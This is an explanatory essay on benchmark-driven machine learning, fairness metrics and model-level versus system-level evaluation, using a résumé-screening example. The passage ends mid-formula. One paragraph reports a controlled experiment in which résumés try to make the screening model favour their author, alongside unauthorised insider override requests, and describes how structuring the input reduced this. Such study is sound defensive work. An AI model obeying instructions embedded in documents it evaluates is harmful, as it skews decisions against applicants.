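# Whether benchmark-driven machine learning research evaluates fairness and safety at system level

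## What benchmarks score and what system-level evaluation means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since the late 1980s, researchers have judged much of their work by benchmarks, shared tests on which their programs compete for the best score. Critics object that an employer, a hospital or a government can learn little from a good score about whether the system it builds from such a program will treat people fairly and keep them safe. They add that competing for scores has drawn researchers away from studying this question. The two sides often use the same words, especially "system", in different senses.

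### From a training set to a leaderboard

A model is the program that a learning algorithm produces. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a job application, and returns an output, such as a label or a score. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a collection of examples called the training set. Researchers keep a separate collection, the held-out test set, out of training so that a model cannot do well on it simply by memorising. A metric turns the model's answers on the test set into a number. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of correct answers.

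Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score of a model $f$ as its average error over the test set. For $n$ test examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, it is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for each answer. If a mistake costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0, the formula gives the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that.

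A benchmark is a fixed dataset or task with a metric, used to compare models. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their benchmark scores. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared standard.

The MNIST benchmark, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its most common version. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes an informal leaderboard that one of MNIST's creators kept on a personal website. In February 1999, the error rates there ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for the best neural network. Current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. Tests for language models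 often have the same form but harder questions. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

In a typical paper, researchers propose a change to a learning algorithm, train a model with it, test the model on one or more well-known benchmarks, and report the score in a table beside earlier ones. If their score is the best, they call it "state of the art" and claim progress on that basis. Using a well-known dataset matters because it counters the suspicion that they chose data to suit their method.

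According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a benchmark score estimates a model's error on new examples from the same source, provided that the test data are independent of the model and that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and are numerous enough. Even small departures from these conditions matter. Barocas and colleagues describe an experiment in which Benjamin Recht and others rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, following the original procedure as carefully as they could. Every model lost accuracy, and the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress, but the ranking of the models barely changed. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that grants most of the critics' complaints, concludes that benchmarks reliably produce rankings rather than scores. It adds that even rankings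 have become less reliable now that models train on huge crawls of the web, since nobody knows how much each model's training has prepared it for the test.

A researcher choosing between algorithms mostly needs a stable ranking, but an employer who wants to know how many good applicants a tool will turn away needs that number measured on the employer's own applicants.

A benchmark may also have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that earlier studies judged how accurately language models screen résumés by their agreement with human ratings or their overlap with people whom employers had already hired. A model can score well on such a test by reproducing the recruiters' mistakes.

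### Fairness, hazard, harm and risk

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two broad approaches in research on machine learning fairness, individual fairness and group fairness.

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for a task have similar chances of each outcome. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that applicant $x$ gets an interview, and let $d(x,y)$ measure, from 0 to 1, how much applicants $x$ and $y$ differ in what the job requires. Then for every pair of applicants

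$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

If two applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. The difficulty is in choosing $d$, which the formula does not specify. Somebody has to decide whether a foreign degree or two years out of work makes an applicant different for the purposes of the job.

Group fairness is the requirement that a rate, such as acceptance or error, be equal across groups. For acceptance and two groups $A$ and $B$, the condition is

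$$P(\text{interview} \mid A) = P(\text{interview} \mid B)$$

A version based on errors would compare the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects in each group. To check either version, evaluators need a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a metric separately for each group or condition instead of as one average.

Equal error rates and equal acceptance rates can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 50 in group $A$ and 30 in group $B$ are qualified. A screener that makes no mistakes interviews 50 people from $A$ and 30 from $B$, so its error rates are equal (both zero) but its acceptance rates are not. To interview 40 from each group, it must reject at least ten qualified people in $A$ and accept at least ten unqualified people in $B$. Dean and colleagues therefore treat the choice of criterion as a normative judgement about which biases matter most.

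Neither formula measures competence, either. A tool that gave every applicant the same chance by lottery would satisfy both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, raises this as a practical problem because auditors often assume that a tool can do its job, when an apparently neutral result may only mean that it cannot tell candidates apart. A fair hiring tool therefore also has to be reasonably accurate, so accuracy and fairness do not simply compete.

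The vocabulary of safety comes from engineering. A harm is an injury or loss to somebody. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions, and risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Sources agree on risk but differ slightly on hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of experts, uses "hazard" for events and activities, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on safety engineering, uses it for any potential source of harm.

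If a hiring tool silently discards applications in a file format it cannot read, that flaw is a hazard even when nobody sends such a file. Harm occurs when a qualified person loses a job because of it, and the risk depends on how often this happens and how much the person loses. Unfairness can be analyzed in the same way. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses biased output from a language model as its worked example of a hazard, with a severity and a likelihood to assess.

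### One hiring tool at three levels

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* cites a figure that roughly 90% of employers now "allegedly" use automated tools to filter and rank applicants. Such a tool exists at three levels, and whether it is fair can depend on the level.

- **The model** reads an application and returns a score.
- **The product** is what a vendor sells: the model plus the instructions it receives, the filters that drop some applications before or after scoring, and the screen on which recruiters see a ranked list.
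- **The employer's process** includes the product and also the recruiters who read the list (or only its first page), the managers who set their targets, and the applicants, who may learn what the tool favours and write accordingly.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. The model gives a passing score to 100 of each, so its acceptance rates are equal, at 20%. A filter in the product removes anyone with more than a year's gap in employment, including 10 of the men and 40 of the women who passed. The recruiters see the remaining 90 men and 60 women, or 18% of the male applicants and 12% of the female applicants. If they pick 30 people without regard to sex, they will on average interview 18 men and 12 women. If they know about the filter and look again at the people it removed, they might interview 15 of each. Nobody could have predicted either result from the model's scores alone.

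The filter and the recruiter are components of a system. Composition means joining components into a system, and also how joining them affects a property such as fairness. Fair components can form an unfair system, as this example shows and as has been proved mathematically.

Experiments on real models show that a product can behave very differently from the model inside it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions, and treated readiness for use as a property of the configured product, including its screening rules, prompts and permissions. One risk was that a résumé might ask the model to favour its author. Clearly separating the access rules, the evaluation policy and the résumé text within the model's input cut that risk from about 96% to below 6%. It also cut the risk from override requests by insiders without authority from about 65%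 to 1%. These large effects came from changing the product around the model, but the experiment was controlled and does not show what recruiters would do with the results.

When developers speak of an "AI system", they often mean only the product. Their usual publication on the subject, the system card, reports tests of a released model or product, though its name suggests something wider. Official definitions are much the same. Under the European Union's AI Act, whose text appears in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system when further components are added, "such as for example a user interface". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between the two terms unclear. It proposes that the model is the trained parameters and their architecture,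 and that the system is the model plus other components, including an interface.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to drawing the system boundary this way. Dobbe was criticising the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose glossary described a system as models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters. That description leaves out the user, the operator and the organisation, and in Dobbe's view safety is a property only of the whole that includes them. Later documents suggest the objection has had a mixed reception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the 2025 definition word for word. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report still names no people in its definition of a system, but its definition of safety has changed from avoiding harmful outputs to being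 unlikely to cause harm, which concerns outcomes.

The narrow definition has some merit. Sun and colleagues want to determine who owes which legal duty, which is easier when what a vendor controls is separated from what its customers do. They cite a Chinese case over an application called AlienChat, in which the court blamed the application's developers for obscene output, not the underlying model, because components the developers had added elicited it. A vendor with a thousand customers also cannot test a thousand hiring departments before a release. But testing the product still does not test the hiring process, so somebody other than the vendor may have to carry out that second test.

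Model-level evaluation tests a model's outputs on chosen inputs, apart from any particular use. System-level evaluation tests a model together with the software, people and institutions it is used with, by measuring the outcomes they produce. A test that covers a product but measures only its outputs falls between the two. Either kind of evaluation is first-party when the model's developer does it and third-party when anyone else does.

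### The critique as four claims

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) is one of the more careful versions of the critique. It distinguishes evaluations meant to compare learning algorithms from those meant to predict what will happen when a model is used alongside people and other technology. Benchmarks serve the first purpose. A paper comparing two algorithms can reasonably leave out recruiters, but it is a mistake to treat that comparison as a guide to how a model will work in use.

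What critics say about benchmark-driven research then comes to four separate claims:

1. Competition on benchmarks rewards accuracy, and so draws effort away from fairness and safety.
2. Research papers seldom report on fairness or safety.
3. What researchers and developers do report on these properties concerns models and not systems.
4. Different evaluation practices would change this.

The claim about competition is causal, so showing that researchers pursue accuracy does not establish it. They might neglect fairness just as much without leaderboards, and a benchmark could use a measure of fairness as its metric.

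The share of papers that address fairness depends on what one counts. A paper on hiring tools may mention fairness as a reason for the research, measure it in a model by comparing the scores of matched résumés, or measure it in a system in use by following who gets interviews and jobs. Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses in their sample of 200 papers, but a later increase in papers that mention fairness would not by itself show that more papers measure it.

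Even if all machine learning research tested for fairness, it could still be evaluating models rather than systems. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), for instance, reanalyses a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, who had language models rank hypothetical candidates' résumés for a range of jobs and looked for bias by race and gender. The study is a useful measurement of fairness, but it is a model-level evaluation because it involved no recruiter and no applicant whose prospects depended on the ranking.

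The claim about reform is the hardest to establish because it concerns what would happen under rules that mostly do not yet exist. If a conference required a fairness table in every paper, researchers could comply by reporting only model scores. For the claim to hold, new practices would have to lead people to test systems in use and change the ones that fail.

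## How benchmark competition rewards accuracy

Critics claim that competition draws effort away from fairness and safety, and a small example shows the mechanism they have in mind. Suppose a public test set of labelled job applications has equal numbers of qualified men and women, and the best model so far labels 86.0% of the applications correctly. One team trains a model that reaches 86.4%. Another team trains a model that wrongly rejects 15% of the qualified women and 15% of the qualified men, where the old model wrongly rejected 20% of the women and 10% of the men. This model makes as many mistakes as the old one, so its accuracy is still 86.0%.

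If a leaderboard reports only accuracy, a new model that is fairer than a widely available one but equally accurate will only tie with it, even though an employer might well prefer the fairer model.

### From a score to a standard

The team that scored 86.4% can now call its model state of the art. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review by Liao, Taori and colleagues of 107 surveys of evaluation in machine learning, points out that such a claim rests on the assumption that a better test score means progress in real applications. The score itself supports only the comparison with existing methods.

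Next the paper goes to reviewers. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) write that reviewers under time pressure often give too much weight to signals they can check easily, such as benchmark performance. A reviewer can check a gain of 0.4 points in a few seconds, but to judge the fairer model, they have to decide whether equal rejection rates are the right criterion and whether the test set contains enough qualified women for the result to be reliable.

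Accepted papers get cited, and citations help establish the benchmarks those papers use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers often introduce a new benchmark together with a new model. If the model becomes popular, other papers cite the benchmark too, and reviewers soon expect results on it, even where a more specific test would suit the problem better. One study cited in the paper found that, of 3,765 benchmarks, only a small minority were widely adopted. Widely adopted benchmarks can stay in use for a long time. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks.

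In the hiring example, fairness is lost at the ranking step, before a reviewer has seen either paper. The later steps make the loss permanent, because the next team has to beat 86.4% on the same data with the same metric. This can happen without anyone being hostile to fairness. Orr and Kang (2024) compare machine learning to a sport, in which people compete for recognition under standard rules, and competitors in a sport earn no points for anything the rules leave out.

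### The leaderboard as a customer

The most precise version of this argument comes from economics. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, treat people who use language models as consumers and ask what benefit, or utility, each model gives them. They then treat the leaderboard as a consumer as well. They admit that this is an odd thing to do with an inanimate object, but it lets them compare two utility functions directly. In symbols, for a model $m$ with accuracy $a_m$, cheapness $c_m$ and fairness $f_m$, the comparison amounts to

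$$U_{\text{leaderboard}}(m) = g\big(\text{rank}(a_m)\big), \qquad U_{\text{user}}(m) = h(a_m,\, c_m,\, f_m,\, \dots)$$

The function $g$ never falls as a model moves up the ranking, and $h$ never falls when a model gets more accurate, cheaper or fairer.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a leaderboard's utility rises in steps. In their example, a simple method gets 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and the best model 92%. A light model with 85% would be useful to somebody with a small computer, but it would not win anything. Consistent with this, they found that most submissions to the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, were large models with accuracy above 85%.

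Leaderboard rankings also exclude costs. In 2020, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, achieved the best results on several tasks, although most researchers could not have run a model of that size. The rankings exclude fairness too. If a developer makes a model equally accurate for all groups without raising its average accuracy, $f_m$ increases and users who care about fairness benefit, but the model's rank does not change.

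Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a biased model can win a leaderboard, not that leaderboards make people build biased models. They also grant that people build efficient models without any reward from a leaderboard, so the market can supply qualities that leaderboards do not reward. For example, DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of the original's language understanding.

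That reply works less well for fairness than for cost. Whoever runs a slow model pays the electricity bill, so they have a reason to want a faster one. An employer who uses an unfair screening model bears only part of the harm, and the qualified people it rejects bear the rest. The economic model also leaves those people out, because its consumers are the people who use models, not the people whom models judge. A leaderboard could therefore match every employer's preferences perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether models treat applicants fairly.

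Some benchmarks do score fairness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention StereoSet, a leaderboard that ranks language models by how unbiased they are, and SuperGLUE, a language benchmark that considers accuracy on a gender bias test. If fairness suffers, competition causes this only in combination with the choice of metric.

### What a hundred critics say about incentives

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 critical studies published between 2014 and 2024, more than half of them since 2023. A recurring theme is that companies use good scores to attract customers and investors. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Many benchmarks also come from industry and focus on tasks with a high potential economic reward. For academics, the reward is publication,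 and the review quotes a complaint that the field is "turning into a giant leaderboard, where publication depends on numbers and little else".

When a benchmark score is worth this much, people find ways to raise it without improving the model. In 2023, two researchers tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. It regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Another study found that developers had reported how far the training data overlapped with the test data for only 9 out of 30 models. People would have the same incentive to inflate a fairness metric if it were added to a leaderboard.

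The review concludes that academics, companies and regulators want different things from a benchmark. Academics may mainly want to develop methods, and companies want to sell. Regulators have a particular responsibility to consider what happens when somebody uses the model.

Eriksson and colleagues found their studies by following citations to and from well-known critiques, and they generally left out papers that simply propose a new benchmark. This is a sensible way to map the criticisms, but it cannot show how common each problem is or whether fairness would get more attention in a field without leaderboards.

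Lotfi and colleagues worry about lost ideas as well as neglected properties, and they call the loss of ideas an "exaptation tax" on the field. In biology, exaptation means that a trait which evolved for one function later serves another, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody keeps working on them in the meantime. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, for example, many researchers left neural networks, which now underlie nearly all of modern AI, for support vector machines, a rival method that did better on the benchmarks of the day.

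They think the tax matters more now because researchers have begun to ask a different kind of question. Researchers used to ask whether machines can behave intelligently, and they could settle the right answers before a test began, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. Now they increasingly ask whether machines can behave intelligently while being aligned with human values, interpretable and safe, and people must agree on what would count as success before they can test for it. Adopting a benchmark too early would steer the field towards whichever definition caught on first.

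This is a reasonable concern, but the evidence for it is thin. Every neglected idea the paper cites eventually succeeded, and nobody can count the neglected ideas that did not. Lotfi and colleagues concede this, and compare their case to protecting species whose value is still unknown. They also concede that computing costs and the influence of industry may have narrowed research. Some of their own evidence counts against the concern. The major machine learning conferences now list safety and fairness among their topics, and in 2023, 2024 and 2025 they gave awards to work on alignment and safety. Benchmark competition has not excluded that work, although it may well have slowed it.

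### The case for competition

In his essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt grants most of these complaints but argues that benchmarks, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning", have been the main way the field advances. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test sets away. Instead they put them on the internet and competed on them for years, which should have ruined the tests. Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper on lost ideas, are both co-authors of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*.

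The evidence suggests that the progress was real and that models had not merely adapted to familiar test sets. Liao and colleagues report that even a decade of reuse led to little or no overfitting on popular benchmarks, including the image benchmarks MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Recht and others found similar evidence when they rebuilt test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). On one version of their new ImageNet test, none of the thirteen best models moved more than one place in the ranking.

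Model rankings hold even when the dataset changes. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their order on ImageNet. A harder test is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be similar to ImageNet in size but as different as possible in everything else. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an experiment in which Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known learning algorithms on ImageNot. The improvements from one algorithm to the next were similar to those on ImageNet, so the best algorithm on ImageNet also did well on ImageNot.

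The defence answers one criticism convincingly, because competition on a narrow test did find methods that were also more accurate on another dataset. In the hiring example, this gives some reason to expect that the model that scored 86.4% would also be more accurate on another employer's applications, but no reason to expect that it would reject fewer qualified women.

The defence is also weaker for today's language models, since their training prepares some of them better than others for a given test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) shows that models can rank quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, although both test mathematics. The two rankings agreed much better when the researchers first trained every model on the task, a step that few leaderboards include.

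### Scoring several properties at once

If fairness drops out because the leaderboard has no column for it, the obvious repair is to add one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, known as HELM, did this on a large scale in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). HELM is a grid. Its rows are scenarios, such as answering questions or detecting toxic comments, and its columns are metrics. Besides accuracy they cover:

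- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- robustness, or whether its answers survive small changes such as typing errors;
- fairness, bias and toxicity;
- efficiency.

An evaluator fills a cell in HELM's grid by choosing a scenario, a model, a way of adapting the model to the task (for instance, by putting a few worked examples in its input) and a metric. The grid makes gaps visible, and HELM also lists scenarios and metrics that it lacks. A reader can see a model's fairness and accuracy on the same task side by side, but the grid does not show which model is best overall.

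*Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022), which is about search systems, suggests three ways to rank systems on several measures at once: setting a limit on cost and ranking the systems within it by accuracy, setting a minimum accuracy and ranking by cost, or combining everything into a weighted score. Only the weighted score ranks every system, but it could let extra accuracy make up for unfairness. A limit on unfairness would prevent this. For example, if a leaderboard admitted only screeners whose error rates for men and women differed by less than three points, it would exclude a screener with a larger gap no matter how accurate it was.

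*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) ranks models by a weighted score that combines performance (accuracy or a similar metric), speed, memory, fairness and robustness. Developers upload their models, the platform tests them all on the same hardware, and each visitor can change the weights and see a new ranking. This is close to the leaderboard that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had asked for a year earlier.

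These come in different units, so Dynaboard needs an exchange rate. It estimates one from the models already on the leaderboard. Sort the $n$ models by performance, take each pair of neighbours, divide their difference in a metric $M$ by their difference in performance, and average the results:

$$\text{AMRS}(M) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M(x_i)-M(x_{i+1})}{\text{perf}(x_i)-\text{perf}(x_{i+1})}\right|$$

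The abbreviation stands for average marginal rate of substitution, an economist's term for how much of one good people give up to get a little more of another. If the rate for memory is half a gigabyte per point of accuracy, then every gigabyte saved is worth two points. The Dynascore of a model $x$ is the weighted sum of its converted metrics:

$$\text{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_{M} w_M \cdot \frac{M(x)}{\text{AMRS}(M)}$$

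The rate for performance itself is 1. By default, performance gets half of the weight and the other four metrics share the rest equally, so fairness gets an eighth.

### When the weights pick the winner

Suppose a leaderboard has only two résumé screeners and scores only accuracy and fairness, both out of 100. Model A has 90 for accuracy and 80 for fairness, and Model B has 86 and 90. They differ by 10 points of fairness and 4 of accuracy, so the exchange rate is 10/4, or 2.5 fairness points per accuracy point. Dividing by 2.5 converts A's fairness score to 32 accuracy points and B's to 36. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on fairness, A scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 32 = 66.8 and B scores 0.6 × 86 + 0.4 × 36 = 66.

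| Weight on accuracy | Weight on fairness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | **66.8** | 66.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 55.2 | **56.0** |

Each model is the same in every row, so whether A or B is "state of the art" depends entirely on how much weight someone gives fairness. The middle row is a tie because, with only two models, the formula always sets the exchange rate so that their advantages cancel out.

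If a Model C is added with 80 for accuracy and 93 for fairness, and the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, the ranking of A and B changes. C is 3 points higher than B on fairness and 6 points lower on accuracy, a ratio of 0.5. This lowers the average rate from 2.5 to 1.5, so each point of fairness adds more to the score. A now scores 75.3, B 75.6 and C 72.8, so adding the lowest-scoring model has moved B ahead of A.

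Combining several metrics or tasks into one ranking is a known problem in voting theory, with each metric or task corresponding to a voter and each model to a candidate. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) recounts that Zhang and Hardt applied the theorem to multi-task benchmarks and found a trade-off between diversity and stability, in which an irrelevant change can disturb the ranking more when the tasks are more varied. According to Hardt's essay, adding weak models to popular benchmarks of this kind can change the order at the top. The stable rankings that made ImageNet so useful are therefore hard to keep when a leaderboard is meant to cover everything people care about.

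The exchange rate has a further weakness when the metric is fairness, because it is derived from differences among the models developers happen to have built and does not reflect how much a wrongful rejection harms the person rejected. Ma and colleagues describe it as only a starting point that users should adjust. But to adjust it, users need a basis outside the formula for deciding how many points of accuracy a point of fairness is worth.

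Dynaboard's first results show that adding a fairness score to a leaderboard may have little effect on its rankings. DeBERTa, the most accurate model on all four of its tasks, also had the highest Dynascore on all four. On the hate speech detection task, it ranked first despite having the lowest fairness score of the five large language models tested (83.6, against 86.7 for the highest). Adding other measures can also help a model with a low fairness score rank higher. When Ma and colleagues gave more weight to speed and memory on another task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, a small and fast model called FastText rose from last place to third, although it had the worst fairness score of the models ranked.

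Whether a fairness score measures fairness at all is a separate question from how much weight to give it. Dynaboard changes words that indicate a person's gender or ethnicity, such as "he" to "they" or "James" to "Jamal", and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. A program that always gives the most common answer therefore scores a perfect 100. When the task was to judge whether texts were positive or negative, this program ranked above FastText, even though it was right far less often. Ma and colleagues knew that the metric was crude and worried that it might encourage false claims of fairness, but they preferred an imperfect metric to none.

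### How much weights matter in practice

Changing how a benchmark weights its criteria does not always change the ranking much. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests AI agents on the work of investment bankers, using lists of criteria that professionals weighted by importance. GPT-5.4 stayed first under every alternative weighting tested, and no model moved by more than one place. All of the criteria concern how well an agent does one kind of job, so a good agent tends to do well on most of them. Weights would probably matter more if doing well on some criteria meant doing worse on others.

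*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much broader benchmark, and its results at least partly support this. It tested ten language models in 48,540 conversations with simulated users, using 809 metrics derived from 26 existing benchmarks. The positive metrics check that a model does something helpful, such as encouraging a student to reason independently, and the negative ones check that it avoids something harmful, such as flattery or a medical diagnosis it should not make. The models passed 68.7% of the positive checks and 53.1% of the negative ones.

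The researchers then averaged the results in two ways, once with every conversation counting equally and once with every benchmark counting equally. This makes a difference because two of the 26 benchmarks supply more than half of the negative metrics. On the positive metrics the order of the ten models stayed the same. On the negative ones it changed:

| Model | Harms avoided, conversations equal | Harms avoided, benchmarks equal |
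|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

Terra avoided harm most often under either averaging method, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, came last under both. Second place depended on the method, so a company that wanted to advertise "second place for safety" could have chosen the one that favored its model. The positive ranking also depended on which benchmarks were included, since Luna would have beaten Terra if the researchers had left out either of two benchmarks. Some models did unexpectedly well on individual benchmarks. GLM-5.2 came ninth out of ten on the positive metrics overall but first on a benchmark of support for creative work.

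Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that a model has a profile of strengths and weaknesses, and that no single ranking should be treated as fixed. That seems right, though it was mostly models with similar scores that swapped places. Despite its name, ImpactBench is still a model-level evaluation. Its users were simulated and another language model judged the conversations, so it measures behaviour that might affect people, not the effects themselves.

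### Suites without a ranking

If the weights depend on values, one response is to stop combining the numbers. In *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024) propose replacing fairness leaderboards with suites of fairness benchmarks, each covering a range of possible harms for one kind of task. They would report the results side by side.

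Their best example is software that writes captions for images. Some blind people want captions to include people's apparent gender because it gives useful social context. Some transgender and non-binary people object to any software that guesses gender. One benchmark could reward correct guesses and another could reward not guessing. An average of the two scores would describe a compromise that might suit neither group, but a developer could at least see from the separate scores what is lost with each choice.

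The same holds for a language model that helps choose scholarship winners. One model might ignore race and another might consider it, and which is acceptable depends on the scholarship's purpose and the law. No improvement in the models would remove that disagreement. Wang and colleagues would therefore count a new way to control such a trade-off as progress, even if no model scores best on every measure.

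They would still let experts who know a particular use well rank models for it on a specialised leaderboard, provided that the experts state which values they put first. They also find existing suites inadequate, writing that HELM and its successors have often combined whatever benchmarks were convenient. Several test fairness only with multiple-choice questions, although a model's answers to these do not reliably predict what it will write freely. Many check only that a model treats all groups identically, even though the same mistake can do more harm to members of one group than of another.

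The harder objection to fairness suites is that researchers may have little incentive to run them. Accuracy leaderboards would presumably continue, and researchers could still climb them without running a suite. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted leaderboards to require extra figures because they saw little incentive for developers to publish them voluntarily. Wang and colleagues suggest that peer reviewers could consider a suite's results when judging a new method. Reviewers would then have to read a page of conflicting numbers and think about what the model is for, in the time they now have to check a single score.

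## The assumptions that let accuracy stand for fitness for use

Reviewers can often accept a paper about a learning algorithm without asking what its model is for, because the paper can be good regardless, but anyone who wants to use the model has to ask. Hutchinson and colleagues compare "Is this a good model?" to "Is this a good glass?", which has a different answer for a parent giving a toddler a drink than for an employee pouring wine for their boss.

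They call an evaluation that compares learning algorithms learner-centric, and one that predicts how a model will do in use application-centric. In their shorthand, where the "ecosystem" is everything the model will work with, the two goals are

$$\text{Understand}(\text{Learner}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Understand}(\text{Model} + \text{Ecosystem})$$

This distinction is about why someone runs a test, whereas model-level and system-level evaluations differ in what they test. An employer who tries a model on job applications it has received in the past has a specific use in mind but is still testing only the model.

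Which metrics are useful depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A résumé screener usually returns a score, and the employer picks a threshold above which applicants get an interview. Researchers often report a metric called AUC, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. AUC is suitable for comparing algorithms because it does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold. But the employer will use only one threshold, and an algorithm with a good AUC can still perform poorly at that threshold. The meaning of "robust" also depends on the purpose. A researcher may mean that an algorithm still works when the training data change, while an employer may mean that a résumé gets the same score in a different font.

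### Six steps from an application to a score

Treating accuracy as a measure of fitness for use means replacing an understanding of a model and its ecosystem with a count of correct answers. Hutchinson and colleagues break this step into six assumptions and write each one as an approximation. The notation shows where each piece of information is lost, even though nobody can calculate "understanding". One of their examples is an imaginary app that helps blind people identify groceries in their pantries from photographs.

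They begin with consequentialism, the view that only its consequences make an action good or bad. On this view, to understand the model in its ecosystem is to know how much good it does, or its utility:

$$\text{Understand}(\text{Model} + \text{Ecosystem}) \approx \text{Utility}(\text{Model} + \text{Ecosystem})$$

This leaves out how the developers made the model, including whether they had consent to use the photographs and whether they paid the people who labelled them fairly. It also leaves out duties, such as obeying the law and involving blind people in the design. Consequentialism can take into account the effects of underpaying workers, but Hutchinson and colleagues argue that researchers in practice look mainly at the direct effects of introducing the finished model.

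Next, the evaluator replaces the ecosystem with a dataset. Hutchinson and colleagues call this assumption abstractability from context. The setting shrinks to the inputs $X$ (here, the photographs) and the correct answers $Y$, and the model shrinks to its predictions $\hat{Y}$:

$$\text{Utility}(\text{Model} + \text{Ecosystem}) \approx \text{Utility}(\hat{Y}, X, Y)$$

This step leaves out the cook and anything the app does when the model is unsure, such as asking a sighted helper. It also leaves out feedback effects. For example, people may start buying the brands that the app recognises best. The step also assumes that every input has a single correct answer that somebody can know. This is harmless for a tin of tomatoes but not for a loan application, because a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

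Once the model has made its prediction, evaluators usually stop looking at the input. This is input myopia:

$$\text{Utility}(\hat{Y}, X, Y) \approx \text{Utility}(\hat{Y}, Y)$$

An evaluator who has discarded $X$ can no longer tell which photographs the model got wrong. The mistakes might cluster on ingredients from less common cuisines, or on products that people with a medical condition depend on. Any disaggregated evaluation needs this information, so most fairness analysis is impossible without it.

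The fourth assumption, quantifiability, has two parts. For a single prediction $\hat{y}$ and correct answer $y$,

$$\text{Utility}(\hat{y}, y) \in \mathbb{R} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Utility}(\hat{Y}, Y) \approx E\{\text{Utility}(\hat{y}, y)\}$$

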